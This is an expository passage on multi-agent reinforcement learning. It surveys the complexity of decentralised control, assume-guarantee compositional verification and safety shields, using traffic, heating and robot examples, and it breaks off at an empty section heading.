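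So far each agent's environment has changed slowly or not at all while it improved its policy. Suppose 100 cars travel between two towns every day by one of two routes, and the delay on a route, in minutes, equals the number of cars on it. On the first day, 60 cars take the north route and 40 take the south, for an average delay of 52 minutes. Each day after that, every driver chooses the route that was faster the day before. On the second day all 100 take the south route and are delayed by 100 minutes. On the third day all 100 take the north route, with the same delay, and they keep alternating indefinitely. An even split would delay everyone by 50 minutes.

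Each driver reasons correctly from accurate data. A single driver who moved from the north route to the south after the first day would have cut their own delay from 60 minutes to 41. But each driver assumes the others will stay on their routes, and they are all making the same calculation. If drivers switched one at a time, ten would move and then nobody would gain by switching.

This game has a potential function, so a potential alone doesn't prevent the swings. One such potential is the sum of 1 + 2 + … + l over the routes, where l is the number of cars on each route. It tracks delays, so lower is better. It is 2,650 for the 60/40 split and 2,550 for an even split, but 5,050 when everyone is on the same route. The convergence theorems for potential games avoid these swings by requiring small steps.

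One way to take small steps is a partial update, in which only a fraction of the drivers on the slower route switch each day. If the fraction is a tenth, the split goes from 60/40 to 54/46 and then to about 49/51. It ends up alternating between roughly 53/47 and 47/53, with an average delay of 50.1 minutes. If the fraction is half, the split ends up alternating between 67/33 and 33/67, with an average delay of 55.6 minutes. The swing disappears only if the fraction shrinks over time or depends on the difference in delay.

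Zhang and colleagues use the same idea in their learning algorithm for Markov games with decoupled dynamics. Each agent's new policy is a weighted mixture of its old policy and the policy that currently looks best. They warn that agents may miscoordinate and never converge if all the weight goes on the best-looking policy, as in the route example. They prove that partial updates converge to a Nash equilibrium if the game has a potential.

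Agents that all adapt at once can also end up worse off than under their original policies. In another example by Bertsekas, the cost is 0 if two agents choose differently, 1 if both choose 0, and 2 if both choose 1. Both start at 0. Each expects the other to stay there, so each switches to 1, and the cost doubles. If agent 2 knows that agent 1 has switched, it stays at 0 and the cost falls to 0. Having every agent take turns is slow in a large network, so Bertsekas suggests dividing agents into groups, perhaps by location. Agents would coordinate within each group, and the groups would re-plan in parallel. He offers no proof that this keeps the cost from rising.

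Partial updates do not help in every game. Suppose agent 1 earns 1 if two agents choose the same action and loses 1 otherwise, while agent 2's rewards are the reverse. Agent 1 keeps adjusting to match agent 2, which keeps adjusting to differ. Let x and y be the amounts by which agent 1's and agent 2's probabilities of choosing action a exceed 1/2. Agent 1's expected reward is 4xy and agent 2's is −4xy, so gradient learning changes x at the rate 4y and y at the rate −4x.

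With infinitely small steps, x² + y² never changes, so the two policies circle the equilibrium at x = y = 0 forever. Averaged over a full circle, each agent chooses action a half the time, as in its equilibrium policy. A guarantee about average behaviour can therefore hold even when the controllers never settle. With steps of size η, each update multiplies x² + y² by 1 + 16η², so the policies spiral outwards until a probability reaches 0 or 1. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't prevent it.

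This game has no potential function. Cycles like this can also occur with learning methods that don't use gradients. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* cites impossibility results for uncoupled learning, in which an agent's updates do not depend on the other agents' rewards. Under the conditions of these results, no uncoupled learning rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Controllers that learn only from their own rewards are uncoupled, so a designer who wants them to converge has to rely on a special property of the game, such as a potential function.

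### Computing the best joint policy in advance

A designer could try to avoid these failures by computing the team optimum before the system starts and giving each controller its part. Kazemi and colleagues report that if every controller has full information about the state, the best joint policy can be found in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If communication is limited or absent, they report that the problem is NP-hard for a fixed number of steps and undecidable over an infinite horizon. They cite a single paper for these results, but the results have separate origins, most of them older than that paper.

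With full information, the agents can act as one controller, and the problem is an ordinary MDP. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) notes that standard methods solve such problems in polynomial time. However, that time is polynomial in the number of joint states, so even this tractable case is impractical for many networks.

*On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1982) gives an early hardness result for two agents who cannot communicate. Each agent makes one decision after an observation, and a table lists the acceptable pairs of decisions for every pair of observations. For example, controllers at the two ends of a narrow bridge might each see only their own queue, and the table would rule out releasing traffic from both ends. The problem is to decide whether each agent can follow a fixed rule, based only on its own observation,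 so that their decisions are always acceptable together. A similar difficulty arises with shields, because a set of jointly safe actions may not split into separate lists of safe actions for each agent.

If both agents have two possible decisions, the problem is easy. Ruling out one decision forces the agent to take the other, which may force a decision by the other agent, and a fast algorithm can check whether these chains contradict each other. If one agent has three possible decisions, ruling out one still leaves two, and the problem becomes NP-complete. This means no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If each agent has 20 possible observations and three possible decisions, there are about 10¹⁹ pairs of rules to choose from. *Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* (Tsitsiklis and Athans, 1985) shows that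 with three or more agents, two decisions each are enough to make the problem NP-complete.

These agents decide only once, so the difficulty cannot come from hidden dynamics or long horizons. *Intractable Problems in Control Theory* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1986) then proves that a discrete version of Hans Witsenhausen's well-known decentralised control problem is also NP-complete, which explained why attempts to solve it by computer had failed.

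Bernstein, Givan and colleagues prove a much stronger result for decentralised partially observable MDPs in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. In these models, several agents share a reward, and each chooses actions based only on its own history of observations. Even with two agents and a horizon shorter than the number of states, deciding whether some joint policy earns at least a given reward is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in exponential time. The hardest problems in this class provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas NP-hardness rules one out only if the unproved conjecture P ≠ NP is true.

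The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a control problem. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of given types can cover a large square board so that all neighbouring tiles match. In the control problem, the process picks two squares at random and shows each agent the location of one. Each agent then names a tile for its square. They are penalised if they name different tiles for the same square or incompatible tiles for neighbouring squares. Neither sees the other's square, so they can be sure of avoiding penalties only if both answer from the same correct tiling of the whole board. Twenty bits per coordinate are enough to locate any square on a board of about a trillion, while the control problem stays small because it records only how the two squares relate.

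A controller that knew both locations would only need to pick two tiles that fit together. The difficulty therefore comes from dividing information between the agents, not necessarily from a lack of information overall. Bernstein and colleagues show that the problem is just as hard when the agents' combined observations always reveal the full state.

No efficient method can therefore find the team optimum in every decentralised system. But this is a worst-case result. The proof uses systems whose controllers must memorise the solution to a large puzzle, which road networks do not usually require, and it does not show how often real systems are this hard. It also concerns the best joint policy, and a designer may accept less, such as the guarantee of almost half the team optimum for decoupled agents with diminishing returns.

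Over an infinite horizon, some questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. This is true even for a single controller with a partial view of the state, which is the special case of a decentralised system where the other agents have no choices to make. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013), which Kazemi and colleagues cite, traces the result to earlier work on probabilistic automata, machines that change state at random as they read a string of symbols. A controller that observes nothing has to choose its whole sequence of actions in advance, and that sequence corresponds to the string the automaton reads.

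No algorithm can always tell whether some string makes such a machine succeed with at least a given probability. Accepting a rough answer does not help in general. Even if we know that either some string succeeds with probability at least 0.99 or none succeeds with probability above 0.01, no algorithm can always tell which is true.

The proofs allow the controller unlimited memory. If the designer fixes the amount of memory, as with policies that react only to the current local state, there are only finitely many action probabilities to choose. An algorithm can then answer the question in principle, though perhaps not in any reasonable time. Discounting also helps if the designer can accept a small error. At γ = 0.9, rewards after the first 44 steps contribute at most 1 per cent of the largest possible total, and ignoring them leaves a problem with a fixed horizon, which may still be extremely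 hard.

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that a different question, whether a controller with finite memory can achieve its objective with probability 1, is decidable. Their algorithm takes exponential time, and the controller may need a lot of memory. For a system with ten states and an objective such as never visiting certain states after some point, their upper bound is 2⁶⁰ memory states. The answer depends on which transitions are possible and not on their exact probabilities, so small errors in the estimated probabilities do not change it.

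Some decentralised problems are much easier than the worst case. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) examines problems in which agents have independent transitions or observations, or work towards specified goals. These problems range in complexity from polynomial time to NEXP, and two algorithms solve useful classes of goal-oriented problems exactly in polynomial time. Communication can improve the agents' performance, but it does not change the worst-case complexity of any class in the paper.

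## Compositional proofs: deriving a system guarantee from separate checks

A designer who cannot compute the best joint policy can still ask whether a given set of controllers prevents bad system-wide outcomes. Checking this directly is hard, again because there are so many joint states, about 8 × 10¹¹ for nine junctions with up to 20 waiting cars each. Compositional verification avoids building the joint model by checking each component separately, under an assumption about the others, and then combining the results with a proof rule.

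### Assumptions and guarantees

The basic statement is a triple, ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩. It means that whenever component M is part of a system that satisfies the assumption A, the system also satisfies the guarantee G. The simplest rule combines two checks. If M₁ satisfies A in any surroundings, and ⟨A⟩ M₂ ⟨G⟩ holds, then M₁ and M₂ running together satisfy G.

Suppose one check shows that a junction never releases more than five cars per period, whatever happens around it, and a second shows that the next junction's queue never exceeds 20 if at most five cars arrive per period. Together, the checks prove that this queue never exceeds 20. The second junction's guarantee can then serve as the assumption for a third, and so on along the road. Each check involves only one junction, so the work grows in proportion to the number of junctions.

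A contract of this kind also deals with stale local models. A proof that relies only on a stated limit stays valid when the neighbour adopts a new policy, as long as that policy respects the limit, so the engineer needs to recheck only the controller that changed.

### Breaking the circle

The chain rule needs a first component whose guarantee holds whatever the other components do. Many networks have no such component, because queues spill back and each junction depends on all its neighbours. Suppose each of nine junctions keeps its queue at or below 20 cars if its neighbours do the same. These guarantees alone don't prove that all nine queues stay at or below 20, because each one assumes that the neighbouring queues are within the limit.

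Kazemi and colleagues explain why this does not follow. If all nine junctions start with 30 cars, no junction has neighbours that meet the condition, so all nine contracts hold even though every junction is overcrowded.

The remedy, which they take from Kenneth McMillan's 1998 work on hardware verification, is induction over time. It needs two facts:

1. Every queue starts at or below 20.
2. If a junction and its neighbours are at or below 20 now, the junction will be at or below 20 at the next step.

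Together these imply that no queue ever exceeds 20. The reasoning is no longer circular because the proof about each junction's next state relies on its neighbours' current states.

We can carry out such a proof by hand for a heating system that Kazemi and colleagues use as a case study. Sixteen rooms form a ring, and each has a heater with a setting u between 0 and 1. A room's next temperature is

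T′ = T + 0.45 (T_left + T_right − 2T) + 0.045 (−1 − T) + 0.09 (50 − T) u,

where −1 is the temperature outside and 50 that of the heater. Every room should stay between 17 and 23 degrees. If every heater simply stays at u = 0.4, the equation becomes

T′ = 0.019 T + 0.45 (T_left + T_right) + 1.755.

When a room and its two neighbours are all between 17 and 23 degrees, T′ lies between 17.4 and 22.9. This one calculation proves that all the rooms stay within the limits forever if they start there, and it would prove the same for a ring of 16,000 rooms.

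### Adding probabilities

Real components fail now and then, so a useful contract often has to include a probability. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, in *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, model each component as a probabilistic automaton, a generalisation of an MDP in which components synchronise on the actions they share. Their assumptions and guarantees are safety properties with a minimum probability. The triple

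⟨A⟩≥p M ⟨G⟩≥q

means that whenever M is part of a system that satisfies A with probability at least p, the system satisfies G with probability at least q. A finite automaton represents each property by recognising the sequences of actions that violate it beyond repair. This format also covers deadlines, such as finishing within k steps with probability at least 0.75.

The probabilities must hold for every way of making the choices the model leaves open. If those choices are a controller's actions, the proof covers every policy the controller might follow, including any it learns later. An engineer can instead build a fixed policy into the model, which may allow a stronger guarantee, but the proof then covers only that policy.

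In the paper's running example, a controller switches off a device. It should send a warning before the shutdown signal, but with probability 0.2 it doesn't. The device always powers down correctly if it receives the warning, and fails with probability 0.1 if it doesn't. The assumption A is that the warning comes before the shutdown signal, which the controller satisfies with probability 0.8. The guarantee G is that the device never fails.

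To check the device alone, let x be the probability that its surroundings send the shutdown signal without a warning. The device then fails with probability 0.1x. Under the assumption, x is at most 0.2, so the device fails with probability at most 0.02 and satisfies G with probability at least 0.98. In this example, the bound equals the true worst case of the combined system.

This small calculation is a linear programme that maximises 0.1x subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.2. Multi-objective model checking does the same for larger components. It searches for a policy under which A holds with at least the assumed probability and G fails with more than the permitted probability. If no such policy exists, the triple holds. Otherwise, the linear programme finds one, which shows the engineer how the component might fail. The check does not involve the other component, and it takes time polynomial in the size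 of the component being checked combined with the automata for A and G.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues also give a rule, which they call circular, for components that depend on each other. First, M₂ must satisfy some property A₂ without any assumption about its surroundings. Then M₁ must satisfy A₁ assuming A₂, and M₂ must satisfy G assuming A₁. Another rule covers components that share no actions, so their random events are independent. If each of two such components succeeds with probability at least 0.9, at least one succeeds with probability at least 0.99.

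They implemented the method in a prototype that extends PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, with a solver for linear programmes. One test used a protocol in which processes in a network use random coin flips to agree on a value. For a version with three processes and about 150 million joint states, PRISM alone took almost 22 hours, while the compositional method took about six minutes and gave the same answer. PRISM alone ran out of memory on two larger versions, each with more than a billion states, but the compositional method solved each in under eight minutes.

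The compositional method did less well in the second test, on Zeroconf, a protocol by which devices choose their own network addresses. The largest model without a time limit had an error probability of 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the compositional bound was 9.0 × 10⁻⁶, correct but almost 10,000 times higher. In all four time-limited versions, the method was also slower than checking the whole system, because the linear programmes were large. An engineer can detect a loose bound without building the full model. The check on M₂ produces the worst behaviour found, and running M₁ against only that behaviour gives a lower bound on the error probability. If the two bounds are far apart, the assumption may have left out too much information.

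### Learning against the worst permitted neighbour

These methods check components that are already modelled. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* instead uses contracts to train the controllers. The components form a networked MDP, and each has a requirement, such as keeping its queue to at most 20 cars for 100 steps.

During training, each controller plays a game against an opponent that chooses the neighbours' states. At every step, the opponent first picks a description of a neighbour's state to show the controller, for example that its queue is between 10 and 20 cars. The controller then picks its action, and the opponent picks the neighbour's exact state from those that fit the description. The opponent can do anything the neighbour's contract allows. The controller tries to maximise the probability of meeting its own requirement.

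Take two junctions in states s₁ and s₂. Let w₁(n, s₁) be the probability with which the first can guarantee in this game that it stays within its limit for n more steps, and define w₂ in the same way for the second. The main theorem then implies that

P(both stay within their limits for n steps) ≥ w₁(n, s₁) × w₂(n, s₂).

The proof is by induction on n. Given the current states and actions, the two junctions' next states are independent, so the expected value of w₁ × w₂ at the next step is the product of two separate expectations. Each expectation is at least as high as it would be with the worst permitted neighbour, and the game defines the value for n + 1 steps as that worst case.

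The product is a valid bound even if failures are not independent over the whole run. A long queue at one junction may well cause one next door, but each factor already allows for the worst behaviour that a neighbour's contract permits. Multiplying ordinary success rates does not give such a bound, because nine junctions that each succeed 95 per cent of the time may all succeed together only 55 per cent of the time.

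Even with the stronger local guarantees, the joint figure falls quickly. If each of nine junctions guarantees 0.95 in its game, the product is

0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63.

For a joint guarantee of 0.95, each junction must succeed with a probability of about 0.9943, so it can fail in less than 0.6 per cent of runs rather than 5 per cent. With 100 junctions, each could fail only about once in 1,950 runs.

The opponent must be able to react to what happens, or the bound can fail. Kazemi and colleagues also state the bound in a second form, which takes the worst case over complete sequences of neighbour states that satisfy the neighbour's requirement. This form can fail if the sequences are fixed in advance. Suppose two agents each flip a coin in the first period. In the second, agent 1 succeeds if the coins match and agent 2 succeeds if they differ. For any fixed sequence in which agent 2 succeeds, agent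 1's coin matches with probability 1/2, and likewise with the roles reversed. Multiplying these probabilities gives a bound of 1/4, but the two agents can never both succeed. In the game, the opponent chooses the other coin after seeing the agent's own, so each agent can guarantee only a success probability of 0, and the bound is correctly 0.

### What the agents must share

The method reduces communication but does not remove it. At every step, each agent must know its neighbours' progress on their own requirements, either from their reports or by observing it. In the traffic example, a junction learns only whether each neighbour has fewer than 10 cars, between 10 and 20, or more than 20. Robots would need to know each other's missions and which part of the environment the others are in, but not exact positions or speeds.

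Agents may also share a coarse model of the moves each of them could make. The model does not need probabilities, but it must include every possible move. The more behaviour it rules out, the weaker the opponent and the higher the guaranteed values.

If agents share nothing, each must allow for neighbours in any state at any time, including states the contracts forbid. This still gives a bound, but a lower one. Training also requires a simulator of each component in which the opponent can set the neighbours' states freely, which would not be possible on a real road.

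The compositional approach avoids the general problem of optimal control with limited communication, which is undecidable over an infinite horizon, by having each agent solve a two-player game about its own component. The resulting controllers may not be optimal, since real neighbours seldom behave as badly as their contracts permit.

### Three case studies

Kazemi and colleagues used a laptop to train controllers for three systems, with minimax-Q learning and a neural-network version of it. Minimax-Q learning estimates the value of each action, assuming the opponent will respond as harmfully as it can. When it stores these estimates in a table, it provably converges to the exact solution of the game if it tries every action in every state infinitely often and reduces its learning rate suitably. This guarantee does not extend to the neural-network version.

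In the simplest system, two agents start at the top and bottom of a 4 × 3 grid and must swap places without colliding. Movement is deterministic, so a given pair of policies either always succeeds or always fails. The agents are interchangeable, so the researchers trained one and obtained the other's policy by symmetry. Both versions of the algorithm found the solution, in which the agents pass on opposite sides of the grid. Training took ten minutes.

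The second system is the ring of sixteen rooms. Each room must stay between 17 and 23 degrees for 40 steps and reach a temperature between 21 and 22 at some point in those steps. The researchers trained a single policy in ten minutes using three simulated rooms, assuming that the neighbours meet the same requirement, and then used it in every room.

This example shows how pessimistic the worst case can be. A neighbour can satisfy its contract by staying at 17 degrees except for a single step at 21. If a room's two neighbours do this at different times, the room cannot exceed 20.96 degrees, even with its heater at full power. Unless the room starts in the target range or the agents share a model that excludes such jumps, its guaranteed probability is zero, which makes the product for the whole ring zero too.

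But the fixed setting of 0.4 meets the entire requirement. It shrinks the largest gap between any room's temperature and 21.67 degrees by at least 8 per cent at every step, so from any permitted start, all the rooms are within the target range after at most 32 steps. This argument covers all the rooms together and relies on cold neighbours warming up too, which is not part of the contract.

The third system is a 3 × 3 grid of junctions, each of which should have at most 20 waiting cars throughout 100 steps. Training took 100 minutes and again used the symmetry of the network. For the rooms and the junctions, Kazemi and colleagues measured success by running the learned policies in 1,000 simulations at each of several points during training, and plotted the results with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

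Such a measurement estimates how often the requirement holds but does not certify it. If 950 of 1,000 runs succeed, the true rate could easily be more than a percentage point higher or lower. If all 1,000 succeed, a failure rate of 0.3 per cent is still plausible. The neighbours in these runs also follow their learned policies, whereas the theorem requires each controller's value against the worst permitted neighbour. A designer therefore cannot use even a high simulated success rate in the product bound. In the heating example, the fixed heaters succeed in every run, although each room's guaranteed value is zero.

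Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) use sampled data more rigorously in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*. They estimate an interval for each transition probability, then verify a temporal requirement against every value in those intervals. The result holds with a stated probability, because the data may be misleading. However, their method analyses a single model rather than dividing the work between components.

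### When the probabilities are uncertain

To use the triples of Kwiatkowska and colleagues, an engineer must know every transition probability. Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2025), in *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata*, replace these probabilities with formulas that contain unknown parameters, such as a sensor's error rate. Each triple then holds for a region of parameter values, and the conclusion for the whole system holds wherever the regions overlap.

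The main example is a message that passes through a sender, a channel and a receiver. The sender has a collision with probability below 0.1. If the sender meets that bound, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8. If the channel meets its bound, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7. When all three statements hold for every parameter value in some region, the whole system delivers the message with probability at least 0.7 throughout that region.

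As before, the rule can prove less than is true. In another example, it establishes a safety property for a parameter p up to 0.1, whatever the value of the other parameter. Direct analysis of the joint system shows that the property holds for p up to at least 0.25. The first component meets the chosen assumption only up to 0.1, although the second can tolerate values up to 0.5.

Under a further rule, if raising a parameter never increases the probability of success in either component, under any policy, then it never increases that probability in the combined system. The engineer then only has to check the highest value in the parameter's range. The rule applies only if changing the parameter never makes a transition possible or impossible.

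The framework can also give a lower bound on welfare. If each component guarantees a minimum expected total reward under its assumptions, the combined system guarantees at least the sum of these minimums. For example, nine junctions that each guarantee an expected 40 cars together guarantee at least 360. Because the minimums are added rather than multiplied, the guarantee does not weaken with system size the way joint probabilities do. Unlike a price-of-anarchy bound, this lower bound does not limit how much more the best joint policy could achieve.

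Mertens and colleagues also found a mistake in the journal version of the framework they extend. It defined safety properties only over infinite sequences of actions. For example, a system that performs only an unrelated action b forever satisfies the property that action a happens at most once. But deleting the irrelevant actions leaves an empty sequence, which the definition did not count as safe. Both premises of the chain rule could therefore hold while its conclusion failed. Admitting finite sequences repairs the rule. Mertens and colleagues left implementing their extension to future work.

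Parameters keep the same value throughout a run, but some uncertain probabilities can change during a run. In *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026) study components in which each probability can lie anywhere in a given range. They show that the chain rule fails for these components under some common assumptions.

One of their counterexamples can be restated for traffic. Suppose a junction overflows in each period with an unknown probability q between 0.1 and 0.9, and the event to avoid is an overflow in one period followed by a clear road in the next. If q is the same in both periods, this event has probability q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25. But in the full system, q may depend on what the neighbour is doing. If q is 0.9 in the first period and 0.1 in the second, the event has probability 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81. The local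 check assumed that q was the same in both periods, so its bound of 0.25 does not apply to the full system.

The rule also fails if a probability can take either of two values but nothing in between. Suppose a component allows a bad event with probability 0.1 or 0.9, and the assumption is that the event is avoided with probability at least 0.4. This rules out 0.9, so the component passes a local check that it avoids the event with probability at least 0.8. But in the full system, the other component may make the event possible only half the time. The first component can then use 0.9, and the event occurs with probability 0.45. It is therefore avoided with probability 0.55, which satisfies the assumption but violates the guarantee.

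Mertens and colleagues show that the rule holds when the probabilities can change at each step depending on the full history, and every mixture of two permitted distributions is also permitted. The designer must also combine the components in a way that keeps such mixtures permitted. The common shortcut of multiplying the intervals' endpoints is not enough.

### Who supplies the assumptions

A proof rule does not specify which assumption to use. If the assumption is too weak, the check on the component that relies on it fails, and if it is too strong, no component can guarantee it. An assumption that describes a component in full detail is correct but saves no work. *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples* (2012) identifies the main challenge of the approach as finding a small assumption automatically.

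For systems without probabilities, a learning algorithm can search for a suitable assumption A. It proposes a candidate and checks whether M₂ satisfies G under that assumption. If not, A is too weak, and the run that violates G shows what A should exclude. If it does, the algorithm checks whether M₁ satisfies A. If M₁ can behave in a way that A forbids, the algorithm tests that behaviour on M₂. Either the behaviour leads to a real violation of G, or A is too strict and the algorithm relaxes it.

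Probabilities make the search harder because a violation may consist of many unlikely runs whose probabilities together exceed the limit. According to *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples*, earlier attempts either used an incomplete rule, which cannot prove every true property, or used algorithms that might never finish. The paper proposes learning an assumption that is itself a probabilistic system. Mertens and colleagues point out that this style of reasoning is complete, so a suitable assumption exists for every true specification. Completeness is of limited help, because a component can always serve as its own assumption, and the proof then has to deal with the full system again.

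Another option is to derive the contracts from the task. In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, Klukas and Neary (2026) start with an automaton that describes the team's task and automatically split it into small contracts. Each contract sets a time limit and a required probability of success, and a policy must satisfy it from any state in which the preceding subtask could end. In one test environment, robots that move like chess pieces must hold down pressure plates to open gates for the king.

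The method adjusts these probabilities during training. For example, if a team must complete two subtasks in a row with probability 0.9, the method could require 0.95 for each, or 0.99 for the easier one and 0.91 for the harder. In three benchmarks with five training runs each, the trained teams completed every evaluation task, and comparable methods needed about 7 to 11 times as much training time. The approach assumes that an agent without a current subtask can idle without affecting the others. This is true of robots that can share a cell, but not of a car parked in a traffic lane, because it blocks other cars.

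The choice of contract can also affect welfare. Suppose two robots must never enter a corridor at the same time. If each takes only actions that are safe whatever the other does, neither ever enters. If robot 2 commits to staying out, robot 1 can go in. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build a library of such sets of obligations and certify each set as a whole, so the agents can soundly rely on one another. A learning algorithm then selects the set that earns the team the most reward. Since it can choose only certified sets, a poor choice lowers reward without compromising safety, provided that run-time shields hold every agent to its obligation.

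## Shields and contracts: enforcing the agreement while agents learn and act

A learning controller has to try actions before it knows their effects, so if a proof assumes that every controller keeps within agreed limits, something has to enforce those limits from the start of training. Penalties for unsafe actions are not enough. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained pairs of simulated robots with larger and larger penalties for colliding in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021). With independent learners, this did not reliably eliminate collisions, and on two of the four maps the robots stopped trying to reach their targets. A shield instead blocks any unsafe action the learning algorithm selects before it reaches the system.

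### From a model to a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the method with a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and when the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after opening or closing the valve, the controller must wait at least three seconds before changing it again.

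The designer describes the safety property and the possible behaviour of the tank as two finite automata. Combining them gives a 602-state game between the controller and an environment that can do anything the model allows. An algorithm starts with all the states in which the safety property has not yet been violated. It repeatedly removes states from which the environment can force a move out of the set, until none are left to remove. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the controller can stay safe forever. The shield permits an action only if every possible next state is in this region.

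In the tank example, an open valve can add 6 litres in three seconds, so the shield stops the controller from opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. With the valve closed, the tank can lose 3 litres in the same time, so the shield stops the controller from closing it when the tank holds less than 4. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields block an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model.

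The model needs only the possible next states, not their probabilities, so outdated probability estimates do no harm. In the earlier example, a junction's probability of overflow rose from 0.20 to 0.50 when its neighbour changed policy. A shield against overflow would be the same at either probability, because overflow is possible at both. It would run the extended green phase in every period, at a penalty of 3, even when the expected penalty from overflow is only 2.

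But the model must include everything that can happen. Suppose the inlet delivers 3 litres per second and the controller opens the valve at 93 litres. The tank overflows within three seconds. Once the level rises faster than the model allows, the shield permits every action. It only has to work in environments that fit the model, so the construction counts any departure from the model as a win for the controller and stops restricting it. An engineer could at least use the same event to trigger an alarm. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) applies the construction where the designer has no model in advance, so the shield can only be as reliable as the model the system builds as it runs.

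A shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it. Replacement also works for a finished policy that nobody can retrain. However, if the shield always corrects a learner's mistakes, the learner may never stop making them, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

### One shield for the whole system

With several agents, the simplest design is a central shield that receives the joint state and all the proposed actions. The shield of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues replaces an unsafe joint action with a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible. It is constructed in the same way as a single-agent shield, but the game now has joint states and joint actions, so the computation required grows exponentially with the number of agents. For example, nine cars that can each brake, coast or accelerate have 19,683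 joint actions in every state. On small grid maps, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could compute the shield for two agents but not for more.

Their alternative is a set of factored shields, each responsible for one area of the map. A robot can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it. Otherwise, it stays where it is. In two tasks with four agents each, shielded agents had no collisions in 20,000 training episodes. Unshielded agents had about 207 in one task and 14,419 in the other, though they earned more reward in the second task. On one of the grid maps, two robots with factored shields earned an average reward of 38, compared with 74 under a central shield.

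Factored shields need a default action that is always safe, such as staying put, and a fast-moving car has no such action. They also save little computation if many agents can gather in one area. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead merges the shields of agents that come close to each other. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that these merged shields cover only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they cannot guarantee safety indefinitely. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can slow by 2 metres per second each second needs ten seconds to stop. A shield that looks only five seconds ahead could let it get too close to a stationary car to stop in time.

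### What independent shields lose

All these designs require communication while the agents run. To avoid it, each agent needs its own shield, which lists its permitted actions regardless of what the others are choosing at that moment. Adalat and colleagues show the drawback of this with a small example. The two robots that must not share a corridor are one version of it. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. Only the joint action (1, 1) is unsafe, and the team earns the most from (1, 0).

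One way to split the central shield is to permit an agent any action that appears in some safe pair. Since (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both safe, each agent may then choose 1, and together they can produce the unsafe pair (1, 1). Brorholt and colleagues use a similar example to show that a naive split is unsafe. A cautious split permits an action only if it is safe whatever the other agent does. Each agent may then choose only 0, which is safe but rules out the best joint action. If agent 2 commits to always choosing 0, agent 1's shield can safely permit both actions, which makes (1, 0) available again.

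No pair of independent lists can keep all three safe joint actions. If both agents' lists contain both actions, (1, 1) is possible, so at least one list must have a single action. That leaves at most two joint actions, and the promise determines which ones. If the best choice alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1), a permanent promise by agent 2 rules it out half the time. A promise that depends on something both agents can observe, such as whether the step number is odd or even, could allow the best choice at every step.

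The promise also makes agent 1 depend on agent 2. The cautious lists give up reward, but they keep the team safe even if agent 2 malfunctions and chooses 1, because agent 1 always chooses 0. With the promise, the same malfunction can produce (1, 1), even though agent 1's own shield is working correctly.

In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) measured how much caution can reduce reward for robots that move on a grid, cannot communicate, and see only the cells within a certain radius. The robots chose at random among their permitted moves. The results below are for a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles.

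| Robots | Radius of view | Shield | Collision | Shield failure | All reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | None | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 | Conservative | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 2 | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 0 | Permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 1 | Permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 2 | Permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

With two robots and a radius of 2, both shields prevented every collision, but the conservative one, unlike the other, interfered with the robots' task. It often forces each robot to stay where it is, so the robots reached their targets less often than they did with no shield.

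The permissive shield has a different weakness, in that it sometimes cannot offer a robot any action that is certain to be safe. The table counts these runs as shield failures, separately from collisions. They made up 41 per cent of runs with three robots and a radius of 1. A real robot would still have to do something when the shield fails, so zero collisions does not guarantee that the robots could have continued safely.

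Agreeing on a plan in advance can replace some of the missing information. In another example by Yang and Yoshida, two robots that see nothing reach their targets by following an agreed sequence of positions. Their shields track only how far through the sequence they are. A model checker confirmed that collisions and shield failures have probability zero. But if a wheel slips and one robot falls a step behind, neither robot can detect it.

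### Promises in a fixed order

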